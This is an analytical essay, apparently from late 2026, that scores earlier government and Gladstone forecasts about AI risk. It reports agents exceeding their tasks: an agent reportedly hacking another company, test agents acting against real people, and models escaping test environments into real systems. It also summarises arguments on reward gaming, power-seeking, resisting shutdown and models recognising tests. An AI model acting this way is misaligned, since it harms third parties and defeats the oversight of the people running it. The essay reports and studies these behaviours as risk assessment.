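In the summer of 2026, several agents did things their operators had not intended. In July, an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI said in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic, and a small number of runs went beyond the task. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened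 internet access and introduced live monitoring.

These incidents are evidence that agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, and can do so on real systems. The operators could still stop the agents, so the incidents were not losses of control in the reports' sense. They also don't show that the agents had a goal of escaping, since an agent can break rules while pursuing the goal it was given.

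The operators' success depends on noticing a loss of control in time. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies responded to the incidents by locking systems down, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The most useful outside assessment is METR's October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The international experts had also cited limited capabilities since 2024.

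The review is weaker support than that agreement suggests. Jurkovic and colleagues called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and covered only its models from July, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The finding that AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control still held in December 2026, as far as public evidence shows. The time horizons published alongside it were out of date within months or days. Both can be true because an agent may be excellent at week-long programming tasks and still be unable to keep running for long when people are trying to shut it down.

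### Verdicts

| Judgement | Verdict | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| UK, October 2023: agents "often get stuck in loops" | Held | 7 months, until the interim report |
| UK, October 2023: no system can replicate autonomously | Held | At least 18 months |
| UK, October 2023: AI research "mostly non-automated" | Held | At least 34 months |
| UK, October 2023: future models could recognise tests | Cannot be scored | – |
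| UK, October 2023: capabilities "not sufficient" for significant loss-of-control risk | Held | 7 months, until the interim report |
| International, May 2024: "broad consensus" that AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control | Held | 8 months, until the next edition |
| International, January 2025: the same | Held | 12 months, until the next edition |
| International, October 2025: horizon of over two hours at 50% | Overtaken | 65 days |
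| International, February 2026: horizon of about 30 minutes at 80% | Overtaken | 1 day |
| International, February 2026: horizons doubling every seven months | Not borne out (too low) | – |
| International, February 2026: AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control | Held | At least 10 months |

The October 2025 figure of "over two hours" is marked as overtaken because it no longer described the best models, though it remained literally true. By 19 December, METR had published a time horizon for Opus 4.5 that was more than twice as long.

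The loss-of-control judgements were much harder to contradict than the time horizons because they had no threshold. The experts could have used the UK Government's own list of what a system would need to set one. For example, they could have said they would withdraw the finding if an agent copied itself out of a secured company network and kept running for a week while staff tried to remove it. Testers could then have reported each year how close models were to doing this.

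## Checking the US intelligence and homeland security threat assessments

The US intelligence agencies published no finding on loss of control in their Annual Threat Assessments of 2023, 2024 and 2025, whereas the international experts did publish one, though without a threshold. The assessments, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) releases each March, treat AI almost entirely as something that rival states want, buy and use. They therefore contain little that a scorer can mark right or wrong, and the scorer has to decide how to interpret the agencies' omissions.

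### Thirty-five sentences in three years

The counts below include every sentence in the three editions that contains "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "large language model". Each sentence is assigned to one main subject, and another reader might classify a few differently.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name AI | 3 | 18 | 14 |
| Mainly about states' AI strategies and uses | 1 | 8 | 10 |
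| Mainly about influence operations and repression | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Mainly about the technology in general | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Mention hacking | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mention chemical or biological weapons | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mention AI systems acting on their own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Describe something AI can do | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Contain a yardstick word such as "likely" | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Forecast an event by a fixed date | 0 | 0 | 0 |

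ODNI's 40-page *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) has three sentences about AI. One concerns China's AI and data analysis, which "could expand beyond domestic use". The other two are about emerging technology in general. In one of these, the agencies gave a fairly strong warning that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could "prevent dangerous outcomes". Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, also stressed emerging technologies when she presented the report to the Senate, according to *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment*.

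ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) has much more on AI than the edition a year earlier. It covers Chinese spending on AI, the Chinese military's research into AI for missile guidance, and Russian deepfakes. It also contains the only sentence in the three editions that connects AI with weapons of mass destruction. The agencies listed "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons" among the unintended consequences of progress in AI, but gave no probability or date and did not explain how AI would contribute.

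In the same edition, the agencies described an AI ability most clearly when they explained that AI can speed up drug discovery by predicting how a potential drug might behave in the body. A model that can do this could also help someone look for a poison, but the agencies did not make that connection.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) discusses AI about as often as its predecessor, with roughly 4.5 sentences for every ten pages in both editions. It has fewer such sentences in total because it is shorter, at 31 pages rather than 41. But it covers a narrower range of AI subjects. All 14 of its sentences on AI are about China or Russia, and none describes what a model can do.

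The change in structure explains much of this. ODNI arranged the 2025 edition by adversary, with chapters on criminals, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and dropped the separate technology section it had included in 2023 and 2024. That left no obvious place for viruses and chemical weapons made by AI. Steptoe's *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, called the 2025 edition narrower than earlier ones and noted that criminal groups had moved to the top of the list.

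The technology section returned in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, lists technological challenges as one of the assessment's three main parts, with AI and quantum computing as the critical technologies. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, calls this a structural shift in how the United States frames technological rivalry. The change also partly restored the arrangement of 2023 and 2024, although AI had become much more prominent.

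| Edition | Appeared | Changed | Vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Generative AI, deepfakes, viruses and chemical weapons made with AI, military research in China | The general warning was now about civil liberties, privacy and ethics | The phrase about preventing "dangerous outcomes" |
| 2025 | China's aim to lead in AI by 2030, Chinese military plans for language models, Russian AI on the battlefield | Russian deepfakes went from "developing the capability to fool experts" to "highly-capable" | Viruses and chemical weapons made with AI, generative AI as a tool of repression |
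| 2026 | AI's influence on targeting in recent conflicts | AI became a major theme | AI-made disinformation |

The last row draws on press coverage. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports the agencies' judgements on targeting and on China, which they called "the most capable competitor in this field". Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies left out disinformation.

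Some of the text hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The sentence that Chinese firms are "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance is the same in both years. In the 14 months between the two cut-off dates, Chinese developers went from being well behind in language models to releasing DeepSeek's R1. In 2025 the agencies added that China was experiencing a boom in generative AI, with a large number of new models, but they did not say how good the models were.

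### The few judgements that can be scored

The three editions contain no forecast of an AI event by a fixed date. The closest is the agencies' 2025 judgement that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This judgement is about China's aim, so an American lead in 2030 would not make it wrong. The agencies kept this view in 2026. It was a safe one, because the Chinese government had published its ambition to lead the world in AI years earlier.

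Two other judgements use a yardstick word, which Annex B's weaker claims lacked, but no public evidence could test them because they are about private plans or feelings. The agencies wrote in 2025 that the Chinese military "probably plans" to use language models to invent fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". They also judged Beijing likely to "feel emboldened" to use malign influence more often as it adopted AI.

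In a third judgement from 2025, the agencies wrote that Russia's military use of AI "probably will further hone Russian tactics" in any future conflict with the United States or its NATO allies. Nobody can score this judgement unless such a conflict happens.

The agencies can write better forecasts about technology. In 2024 they reported a projection, based on the number of factories due to open, that China would make 40% of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older and simpler type, by 2025. In the next edition, they put China's share of world capacity for chips of that size and larger at 39.3%. The figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and the second comes from the agencies, but the projection was evidently close.

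AI abilities are harder to count than chip factories, but the agencies could still have made numerical forecasts, such as how many months the best Chinese model would trail the best American one, or what share of a standard set of hacking tasks it would complete. Congress would have learned more about the competition from either forecast than from a list of the industries in which China uses AI.

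| Judgement | Verdict | Score or duration |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI, 2023: Chinese AI "could expand beyond domestic use" | Cannot be scored | – |
| ODNI, 2024: AI-generated viruses or new chemical weapons as possible consequences | Cannot be scored | – |
| ODNI, 2024: Russia "may use" generative AI for influence | Cannot be scored | – |
| ODNI, 2024: governments "likely" to use generative AI for repression in the next several years | Cannot be scored yet | 0.11 if it holds |
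| ODNI, 2024: China to make 40% of 28-nanometre chips by 2025 | Held | No probability given |
| ODNI, 2025: China has a strategy to lead in AI by 2030 | Held | 12 months, until the next edition |
| ODNI, 2025: Chinese military "probably plans" to use language models | Cannot be scored | – |
| ODNI, 2025: AI "probably will" improve Russian tactics in a future conflict | Cannot be scored | – |

The score of 0.11 uses the midpoint of the American range for "likely", 67.5%. "Several years" has no end date, so a scorer would also have to choose one.

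### The Homeland Threat Assessments

The Department of Homeland Security's assessments cover dangers inside the United States, so they focus more on attacks and less on national strategies. The 2024 edition came out in September 2023, a month before the UK papers. In it, the department warned that hackers had begun testing malware developed with AI, and that such tools could make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect. ODNI's March 2024 report covered this only in its phrase about computer viruses.

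The department also judged that AI tools would probably help foreign influence campaigns by making synthetic text, images and audio cheaper and better. On a lenient reading, this forecast came true and scores 0.11. ODNI later described pro-China accounts that in 2024 used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion. On a strict reading, the forecast can't be scored, because the use of AI doesn't show that the campaigns worked any better.

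### How to score silence

A forecast can be wrong, but a missing one can only be missed. The Annual Threat Assessment covers the whole world in 30 to 40 pages, so its writers have to leave out most things, and a critic who already knows what happened can always find something they should have mentioned. An omission should therefore count against an edition only if it meets four conditions:

1. The evidence was public before the edition's cut-off date.
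2. The subject was within the report's scope, which ODNI defines as the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the next year.
3. The evidence would have changed a reader's view of one of those threats.
4. Mentioning it would not have revealed a secret.

ODNI prints the cut-off date on the opening pages, which makes the first condition easy to check. The 2023 and 2024 editions each came out 49 days after the cut-off. The 2025 gap was seven days, based on the 25 March release date given in HSToday's *ODNI's 2025 Annual Threat Assessment Warns of Intensifying Global Challenges from China* (2025). Duley's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* puts the 2026 cut-off at 14 March, four days before release. Slow publication therefore explains very little of what is missing.

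| Edition | Evidence public before the cut-off | What the agencies wrote | Material omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT had been available for seven weeks | Nothing about language models | No, it was too recent |
| 2024 | UK Government: AI almost certain to lower barriers for unskilled hackers | A phrase about computer viruses | Yes |
| 2024 | Loss of control was a main subject of the Bletchley summit | Nothing | No, it was outside the one-year scope |
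| 2025 | International experts: "growing evidence" that AI lowers barriers to chemical and biological weapons | Nothing | Yes |
| 2025 | The UK's cyber authority: AI almost certain to increase attacks by 2026 | A phrase about the Chinese military | Yes |
| 2025 | International experts: "broad consensus" that AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control | Nothing | No, silence was consistent with the evidence |
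| 2026 | ODNI's own account of Chinese influence campaigns that used AI | Nothing about disinformation | Yes |

The omissions on hacking are the hardest to explain, because the agencies discussed the subject at length. In 2024 they said that cheap, anonymous online services were making it easier for low-skilled criminals to start ransomware attacks. They did not mention AI, although the UK Government had identified it as a cause of the same trend three months before the cut-off. The 2025 passages on Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hacking don't mention AI either. The one relevant phrase, about attack networks, is in the passage on Chinese technology, where a reader interested in hacking might well miss it.

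The lack of a weapons warning in the 2025 edition is more serious because the agencies had included one in 2024. Between the two editions, the evidence had become stronger and the Department of Homeland Security had published its report on AI and weapons. A reader comparing the editions would have concluded that the danger had receded. The 2025 edition also dropped the warning about computer viruses, less than a year before Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals were selling ransomware written by AI.

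The agencies did, however, have good reason to leave out loss of control, because they were looking only one year ahead and British and international experts had already judged that AI lacked the capabilities for it. A sentence saying so would have helped readers, who otherwise can't tell whether the agencies left it out for that reason or never considered it.

These omissions should stay out of any average of Brier scores, because a Brier score needs a probability and the agencies gave none for dangers they didn't mention. If a scorer assigned an unmentioned danger a 10% chance, that invented number would affect the result more than anything the agencies wrote. It is better to list the material omissions beside the verdicts.

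### What secrecy excuses

The agencies can reasonably defend their report as an unclassified summary for Congress, since each edition from 2023 to 2025 offered policymakers more information in a classified setting. Members of Congress do receive classified information. Inside Cybersecurity's *Intelligence Community's threat report cites cyber challenges from China* (2024) reports that a closed session followed the open Senate hearing in 2024. ASIS International's *New Report Highlights U.S. Intelligence Agencies' Threat Outlook* (2024) lists AI among the main subjects of the open hearing, so the senators heard more about AI than the written report contains.

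The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 edition's analysis of the cyber landscape but complained that it hedged on specific operations then under way. Secrecy is a convincing reason for leaving out such operations, because more detail might have shown a foreign government which of its break-ins the agencies had discovered.

The agencies can also argue that their job is to watch adversaries and that testing American companies' models is someone else's. This explains why the assessments lack statements about what AI can do. But the argument has become weaker because adversaries use American models. The Chinese group behind the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used Claude, so the best evidence about the group's abilities included what Claude could do.

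Neither argument applies to evidence that was already public. The agencies would have revealed nothing by citing the international report of January 2025 or the Department of Homeland Security's own findings. Secrecy also doesn't prevent them from giving probabilities. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre relied on classified intelligence too in January 2024, but attached probability words to its forecasts. Outsiders would not know that some of those forecasts turned out badly if the centre had not made them publicly.

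Secrecy is an even weaker excuse for dropping a warning without explanation, because the agencies have openly changed their minds on other subjects. In 2023 ODNI admitted that Russian hacking during the invasion of Ukraine "fell short of the pace and impact we had expected". In 2024 it reported that the CIA could not determine the origin of COVID-19, and in 2025 that the CIA had come to favour a research-related explanation. A similar sentence about AI and chemical weapons would have made clear whether the agencies had changed their assessment or only stopped covering the subject.

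The verdicts here apply only to the published text of the assessments. The classified versions may contain excellent forecasts about AI, but outsiders can't check them. In 2025 the agencies named healthcare systems, local governments and water utilities as targets for hackers. Most of the people who run these services will never attend a classified briefing, so the published text is the version they can read.

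## Checking the Gladstone action plan

Gladstone AI, a small company that the State Department hired to study the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a great deal about what AI could do, while the US intelligence agencies wrote almost nothing. The deadline for Gladstone's most specific forecast passed on 3 November 2026, and on a lenient reading the forecast came true. Many of its other predictions can't be scored because they depend on words such as "plausible".

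### The contract and the interviews

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation deals with risks such as chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022 it asked for bids to write a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Gladstone, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract. Work on the plan began a month before ChatGPT's release, according to VentureBeat.

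Gladstone wrote two documents. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) describes the technology and its risks, and contains most of the predictions. Gladstone submitted it the day after the Bletchley summit ended. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposes what the government should do, including creating a new agency with the power to license AI development. Gladstone delivered this plan on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later.

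The authors spoke to more than 200 people over thirteen months, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies and security experts, so only some of them worked at AI companies. Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that a State Department official told CNN the plan does not represent the government's views. Both documents carry a similar notice.

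### Three dangerous abilities in three years

On page 5 of the survey, Harris and colleagues reported that researchers at AI companies feared new systems might be able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks, help design bioweapons, or direct swarms of "goal-directed humanlike autonomous agents" within 12 to 36 months. Harris and colleagues themselves predicted that AI was "very likely" to show at least some of these abilities within three years.

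They had no probability yardstick, but the American intelligence one puts "very likely" at 80–95%, with a midpoint of 87.5%. The phrase "at least some" makes the forecast much less bold than that number suggests. If one ability is enough, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.5³, which is exactly 87.5%. (If the abilities tend to arrive together, each would need a somewhat better chance than that.)

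No public evidence shows that AI can carry out a catastrophic malware attack. Even Mythos Preview's takeover of a simulated company network fell well short of one, because nobody was defending the network.

The evidence on bioweapons is stronger because the forecast only requires AI to assist in designing them. Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which AI improved novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon, meets the lenient standard. The independent studies covered general laboratory skills and computer-based biology, not weapon design, so they can't settle whether the forecast meets the strict standard.

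When the Gladstone action plan forecast the ability to direct swarms of agents, a weak version of that ability already existed. The plan notes on page 24 that GPT-4 could break a task into parts and delegate them to copies of itself. It doesn't define "swarm" or "humanlike", so nobody can tell how much more it was forecasting.

The forecast therefore held on the lenient standard and scores 0.02. It cannot be scored on the strict one.

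Gladstone's other predictions about weapons are vaguer. Gladstone wrote that AI would "plausibly" introduce risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction within four years, by November 2027. Its list of possible weapons on pages 25–28 includes drone swarms, mass disinformation and biological agents that target people by race, but most entries describe what AI "could" or "may" do.

The survey was more definite about hacking. It said models fine-tuned for hacking were "likely to fundamentally change the cybersecurity landscape in the near future". By 2026 AI was changing cybersecurity, but through general-purpose models such as Mythos Preview. The survey had allowed for this elsewhere, noting that GPT-4 had learned to write malware by learning to write code.

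### Human-level AI and who would build it

Gladstone's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly come from other people. The survey reports that executives and researchers at the top companies thought AGI could plausibly arrive within five years, by November 2028. On pages 24–25, it cites estimates that AGI might arrive "with high probability by the end of the decade". According to Egan, the plan also notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had publicly said AGI could be reached by 2028, although others thought it was much further away.

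These passages can accurately report opinion even if AGI never arrives. On page 50, the survey itself says only that human-level AI over "relatively short timescales" seemed plausible.

The definition of AGI will matter a great deal when the dates arrive. On page 2 of the plan, Harris and colleagues required AGI to outperform humans "across all economic and strategically relevant domains". The survey uses "all, or nearly all". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, not all of it. AI could therefore meet OpenAI's definition years before it meets Gladstone's.

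GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made large gains in science, programming and professional work. But when METR tested recent models that autumn, its staff judged that none of the AI tests the models had designed were useful. A model does not meet the plan's definition if people are still better in even one important domain.

The survey was unusually perceptive about who might build advanced AI. Page 20 describes some quantitative hedge funds, which trade using mathematical models, as "likely" to be developing it because they had the money and the technical talent. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. The survey predicted that such firms would be extremely secretive, whereas DeepSeek gave its models away. Still, the survey's warning about hedge funds was more useful than the UK Government's suggestion of Apple and Amazon.

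The Gladstone action plan also called it "unlikely" that open models would overtake the best closed ones, and they haven't. It estimated that open models might match the training compute of closed ones after as little as nine months. By 2026, open models were about four months behind on general tests. Training compute and test scores are different measures, but the gap was evidently no wider than the plan's shortest estimate.

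In a document leaked to the press, which the survey quotes on page 18, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It is too early to rule this out, but in late 2026 several companies were still competing for the lead, and open models were only months behind.

### What loss of control would require

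Harris and colleagues defined loss of control as a possible failure in which an AI system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The survey explains on pages 31–37 how this could happen.

First, developers may train a system to pursue the wrong objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for its score in a boat-racing game. It got a very high score by going round in circles and smashing into objects instead of racing properly. Second, a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. In another game, researchers trained an AI to reach a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI still went to the old location, because it had learned to go there rather than to look for the coin.

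Neither mistake matters much in a game. The danger comes from a third step, which the survey calls power-seeking. A system can't achieve its goal if somebody switches it off, and more resources usually help it achieve more. The survey therefore predicted that a sufficiently capable system would resist being shut down and acquire resources, almost regardless of its goal.

In this argument, catastrophe follows only once a system is good enough at these things to succeed against people trying to stop it. The action plan described the capability level this requires as "currently unknown". That was honest, but it means that no test result could contradict the prediction. The international experts' finding that AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control had the same weakness.

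On pages 46–49, the survey ranks the stages of AI development by risk. It rates testing inside the company as "moderate" risk, below releasing a model to customers and well below letting it learn continuously. But it warns that a test for a dangerous ability has to give the model a chance to use that ability, and that testers would need very tight controls.

This warning looked more accurate in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Both companies paused some of their tests. The Gladstone action plan was right that this could happen during testing, but it mainly described a model persuading its testers to give it more access, which is not how these models got out.

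### A 4% to 20% chance in one year

The plan's most striking numbers come from experts at AI companies. According to Egan, Gladstone asked them how likely they thought it was that an AI incident in 2024 "could lead to 'global and irreversible effects'". Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone described them as informal and probably subject to significant bias.

The word "could" makes it unclear whether the effects had to occur or only had to be possible. "Global and irreversible" is also much broader than it sounds. It might cover the release of a large open-weight model, which the survey calls "an irreversible proliferation event" (p. 42), and Meta released one worldwide in July 2024. The experts were presumably thinking of something much worse. If the question was about a catastrophe, no such catastrophe happened in 2024.

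| | 4% estimate | 20% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score with no event | 0.0016 | 0.04 |
| Brier score if the event had happened | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Chance of one year without an event | 96% | 80% |
| Chance of three such years at the same risk | 88% | 51% |

The lower estimate scored better, but this is very weak evidence that it was the better estimate. A quiet year was the most likely result under both, and it was only 0.96/0.80 = 1.2 times as likely if the true risk was 4% as if it was 20%. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally credible should therefore have raised their confidence in the lower one from 50% to about 55%.

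At that rate, it would take 17 years without a catastrophe to become 95% confident in the lower estimate. This assumes the risk stays the same every year, which is unlikely when companies keep releasing more capable models. A catastrophe would have been far more informative than a year without one, because it was five times as likely under the higher estimate as under the lower one.

Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the action plan, compared developing AI to Russian roulette in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. Companies pull the trigger, find that they are fine and pull it again. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk is about 17%, which is within the range the experts gave. Harris is right that surviving once shows very little, but each year without a catastrophe is slight evidence of a lower risk, and many such years would add up.

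A better reason to doubt the higher figures is that they are hard to reconcile with other researchers' views. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, according to another article in Fortune (2026). That question was not limited to one year, whereas a 20% risk every year would compound to 89% over a decade, and even 4% a year would reach 34%. Either the experts Gladstone asked had a much milder event in mind or they were far more worried than most researchers.

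### Training compute as a marker of danger

The plan proposed that Congress make it illegal to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. A new agency would set the limit, and TIME reported that the plan's example was just above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Gemini. Developers would need permission to train models above a lower threshold.

The plan's worked example has four tiers, with boundaries at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Gladstone has stressed that these numbers are illustrations, not recommendations. On page 5 of the plan, Harris and colleagues wrote that they expected regulators to choose their own thresholds and update them. The example is still worth checking because it shows what a compute limit would have caught.

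The top boundary was too low to mark the point where AI became uncontrollable. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates, which is slightly above the boundary. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used roughly 50 times the boundary's compute. The public has used models above the boundary since 2023 without any known loss of control.

A fixed boundary also becomes easier to avoid as training methods improve. The February 2026 international report cites an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. At those rates, if a model needed 10²⁵ operations when Gladstone delivered the plan, developers could have matched it by late November 2026, 33 months later, with the amounts in this table.

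| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed | Tier in the plan's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | Boundary of the highest tier |
| Twofold | About 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Second highest |
| Sixfold | About 7 × 10²² | Lowest |

In the example, a model that scored 70% on a general-knowledge exam would move up to the second-highest tier whatever its training compute. But developers only had to give the exam to models trained with more than 10²³ operations, so a model efficient enough to reach that score with less compute would not have been tested.

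Limits on training compute also don't cover the computing power people use after training, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the First Proof test. Ranking models by training compute would probably also have rated GPT-4.5 as more dangerous than GPT-5, which was more capable.

It is harder to check whether compute tracked the dangerous abilities themselves, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used for their best models. More compute has generally meant more capable models, so a limit could have slowed progress. But the evidence since 2024 suggests that regulators would have had to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant.

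The Gladstone action plan anticipated part of this problem, warning that better algorithms might eventually make it "impractical" to control advanced AI through computing power. It considered blocking the publication of research on efficiency as one remedy, but conceded that this could harm the American industry and might not be feasible. The survey had named reinforcement learning as another route to AGI if scaling alone failed. Developers did something close to this a year later, and a limit based on training compute did not suit it well.

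### Verdicts

| Judgement | Page | Verdict | Score or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "very likely" to show some of three dangerous abilities by November 2026 | Survey, 5–6 | Strict: cannot be scored. Lenient: held | Lenient: 0.02 |
| AI will "plausibly" bring risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction by November 2027 | Survey, 5 | Cannot be scored | – |
| AGI plausible by November 2028 | Survey, 5 | Cannot be scored | – |
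| Some hedge funds "likely" to be developing advanced AI | Survey, 20 | Held | 0.11 |
| Open models "unlikely" to overtake closed ones | Survey, 41 | Held | At least 37 months |
| AI may become uncontrollable above an unknown threshold | Survey, 6 and 36 | Cannot be scored | – |
| 4% to 20% chance of a "global and irreversible" incident in 2024 | Full plan | No known event | 0.0016 to 0.04 |
| Attempts to steal models "likely to succeed" | Full plan | Cannot be scored | – |
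| Tests cannot confirm that a dangerous ability is absent | Full plan | Held | At least 33 months |

The prediction about theft can't be scored, because a government that had stolen a model would have every reason to hide it. The judgement about tests is among the plan's best. The plan's main concern was that companies would train models to pass tests whose questions they knew in advance. By 2026, models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which was another reason to distrust a reassuring result.

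### The critics and the authors' replies

Much of the plan's most alarming material comes from unnamed sources. One said their company had a "lax approach to safety", and another said their company could not contain an AGI. Readers can't tell which companies these people worked for, or whether their colleagues agreed. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of the sources feared losing their influence over future decisions if they spoke publicly.

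That is a good reason to hide names, but it does not show that the quotations were typical. Reporting how many people at AI companies shared each concern would have addressed the objection without identifying anyone.

Later events make it less likely that Gladstone's sources were isolated cases. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter, under their own names, calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune. Axios quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. But these concerns are about the models of 2026, so they can't show how common such views were two years earlier.

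Other critics thought the tone was too alarming. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" in the plan but also "a lot of real-world threats", according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). The authors also had their own interests. Gladstone sold briefings to officials, and the plan recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Mark Beall, the third author, had left to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched the day the plan came out. He called for safeguards "before we get an AI 9/11", VentureBeat reported.

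This is a reason to prefer the predictions that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make any of the predictions wrong. The Harris brothers replied that they had run an AI company and wanted the industry to succeed. Jeremie Harris argued that a catastrophe could shut down AI research for everyone.

The objections about feasibility have held up best. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, told TIME that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs unless some outside shock changed its approach. By late 2026, officials had asked companies to restrict the release of certain models but had not capped training, even after the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decided to pause some of their work after the incidents.

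Allen also doubted that a ban on publishing powerful open models would work, because American law has limited reach and developers could move to Europe. Edouard Harris called the ban "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and said the authors had looked hard for alternatives. They kept it because removing a model's safeguards is cheap once its parameters are public, and nobody can take the parameters back. That reasoning is still sound, but DeepSeek's success strengthens Allen's objection, because an American ban would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing R1.

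## Adding up the verdicts

Most of the official claims that can be checked turned out to be correct. The wrong ones all underestimated AI, but both findings are weaker than they sound.

The table below covers the main claims about what AI can do and who builds it. It leaves out claims that got no verdict under either rule, and it counts a judgement once even if later editions repeated it.

| Report | Subject | Claims | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict | Error |
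|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK papers, 2023 | Pace, companies, open models | No slowdown; larger models; new competitors; open models not ahead | 4 held | 4 held | None |
| UK papers, 2023 | Biology | Impact "still limited" | Held | Held | None |
| UK papers, 2023 | Hacking | No full automation by 2025 | Held | Held | None |
| UK papers, 2023 | Autonomy | Agents get stuck; no self-replication; people do most AI research; no significant loss-of-control risk | 4 held | 4 held | None |
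| NCSC, 2024 | Hacking | No advanced uses before 2025 | Held | Held | None |
| NCSC, 2024 | Hacking | Minimal help to states with lateral movement | Cannot be scored | Not borne out | Too low |
| NCSC, 2025 | Hacking | Automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Cannot be scored yet | Not borne out | Too low |
| International, 2024 | Biology | "No strong evidence" of weapons risk | Held | Overtaken | Too low |
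| International, 2024 | Hacking, loss of control | No evidence of a shift towards attackers; AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control | 2 held | 2 held | None |
| International, January 2025 | Biology | AI is lowering some barriers | Held | Held | None |
| International, October 2025 | Hacking | "Significant weaknesses" in full attacks | Held | Overtaken | Too low |
| International, October 2025 | Autonomy | Time horizon of over two hours | Overtaken | Overtaken | Too low |
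| International, 2026 | Hacking | AI "cannot yet" attack autonomously | Held | Overtaken | Too low |
| International, 2026 | Autonomy, mathematics | 30-minute horizon; doubling every seven months; even odds on a mathematics exam | 1 overtaken, 2 not borne out | 1 overtaken, 2 not borne out | Too low |
| National Academies, 2025 | Biology | No tool can design a virus from scratch | Held | Overtaken | Too low |
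| Homeland Security, 2023 | Influence | AI will probably help foreign campaigns | Cannot be scored | Held | None |
| Gladstone, 2023 | Dangerous abilities | At least one of three within three years | Cannot be scored | Held | None |
| Gladstone, 2023 | Companies, open models | Hedge funds developing AI; open models not ahead | 2 held | 2 held | None |

Under the strict rule, 20 of the 24 claims with a verdict held, compared with 18 of 28 under the lenient rule. The mathematics forecast counts as an error because of its timing.

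### Ten errors in the same direction

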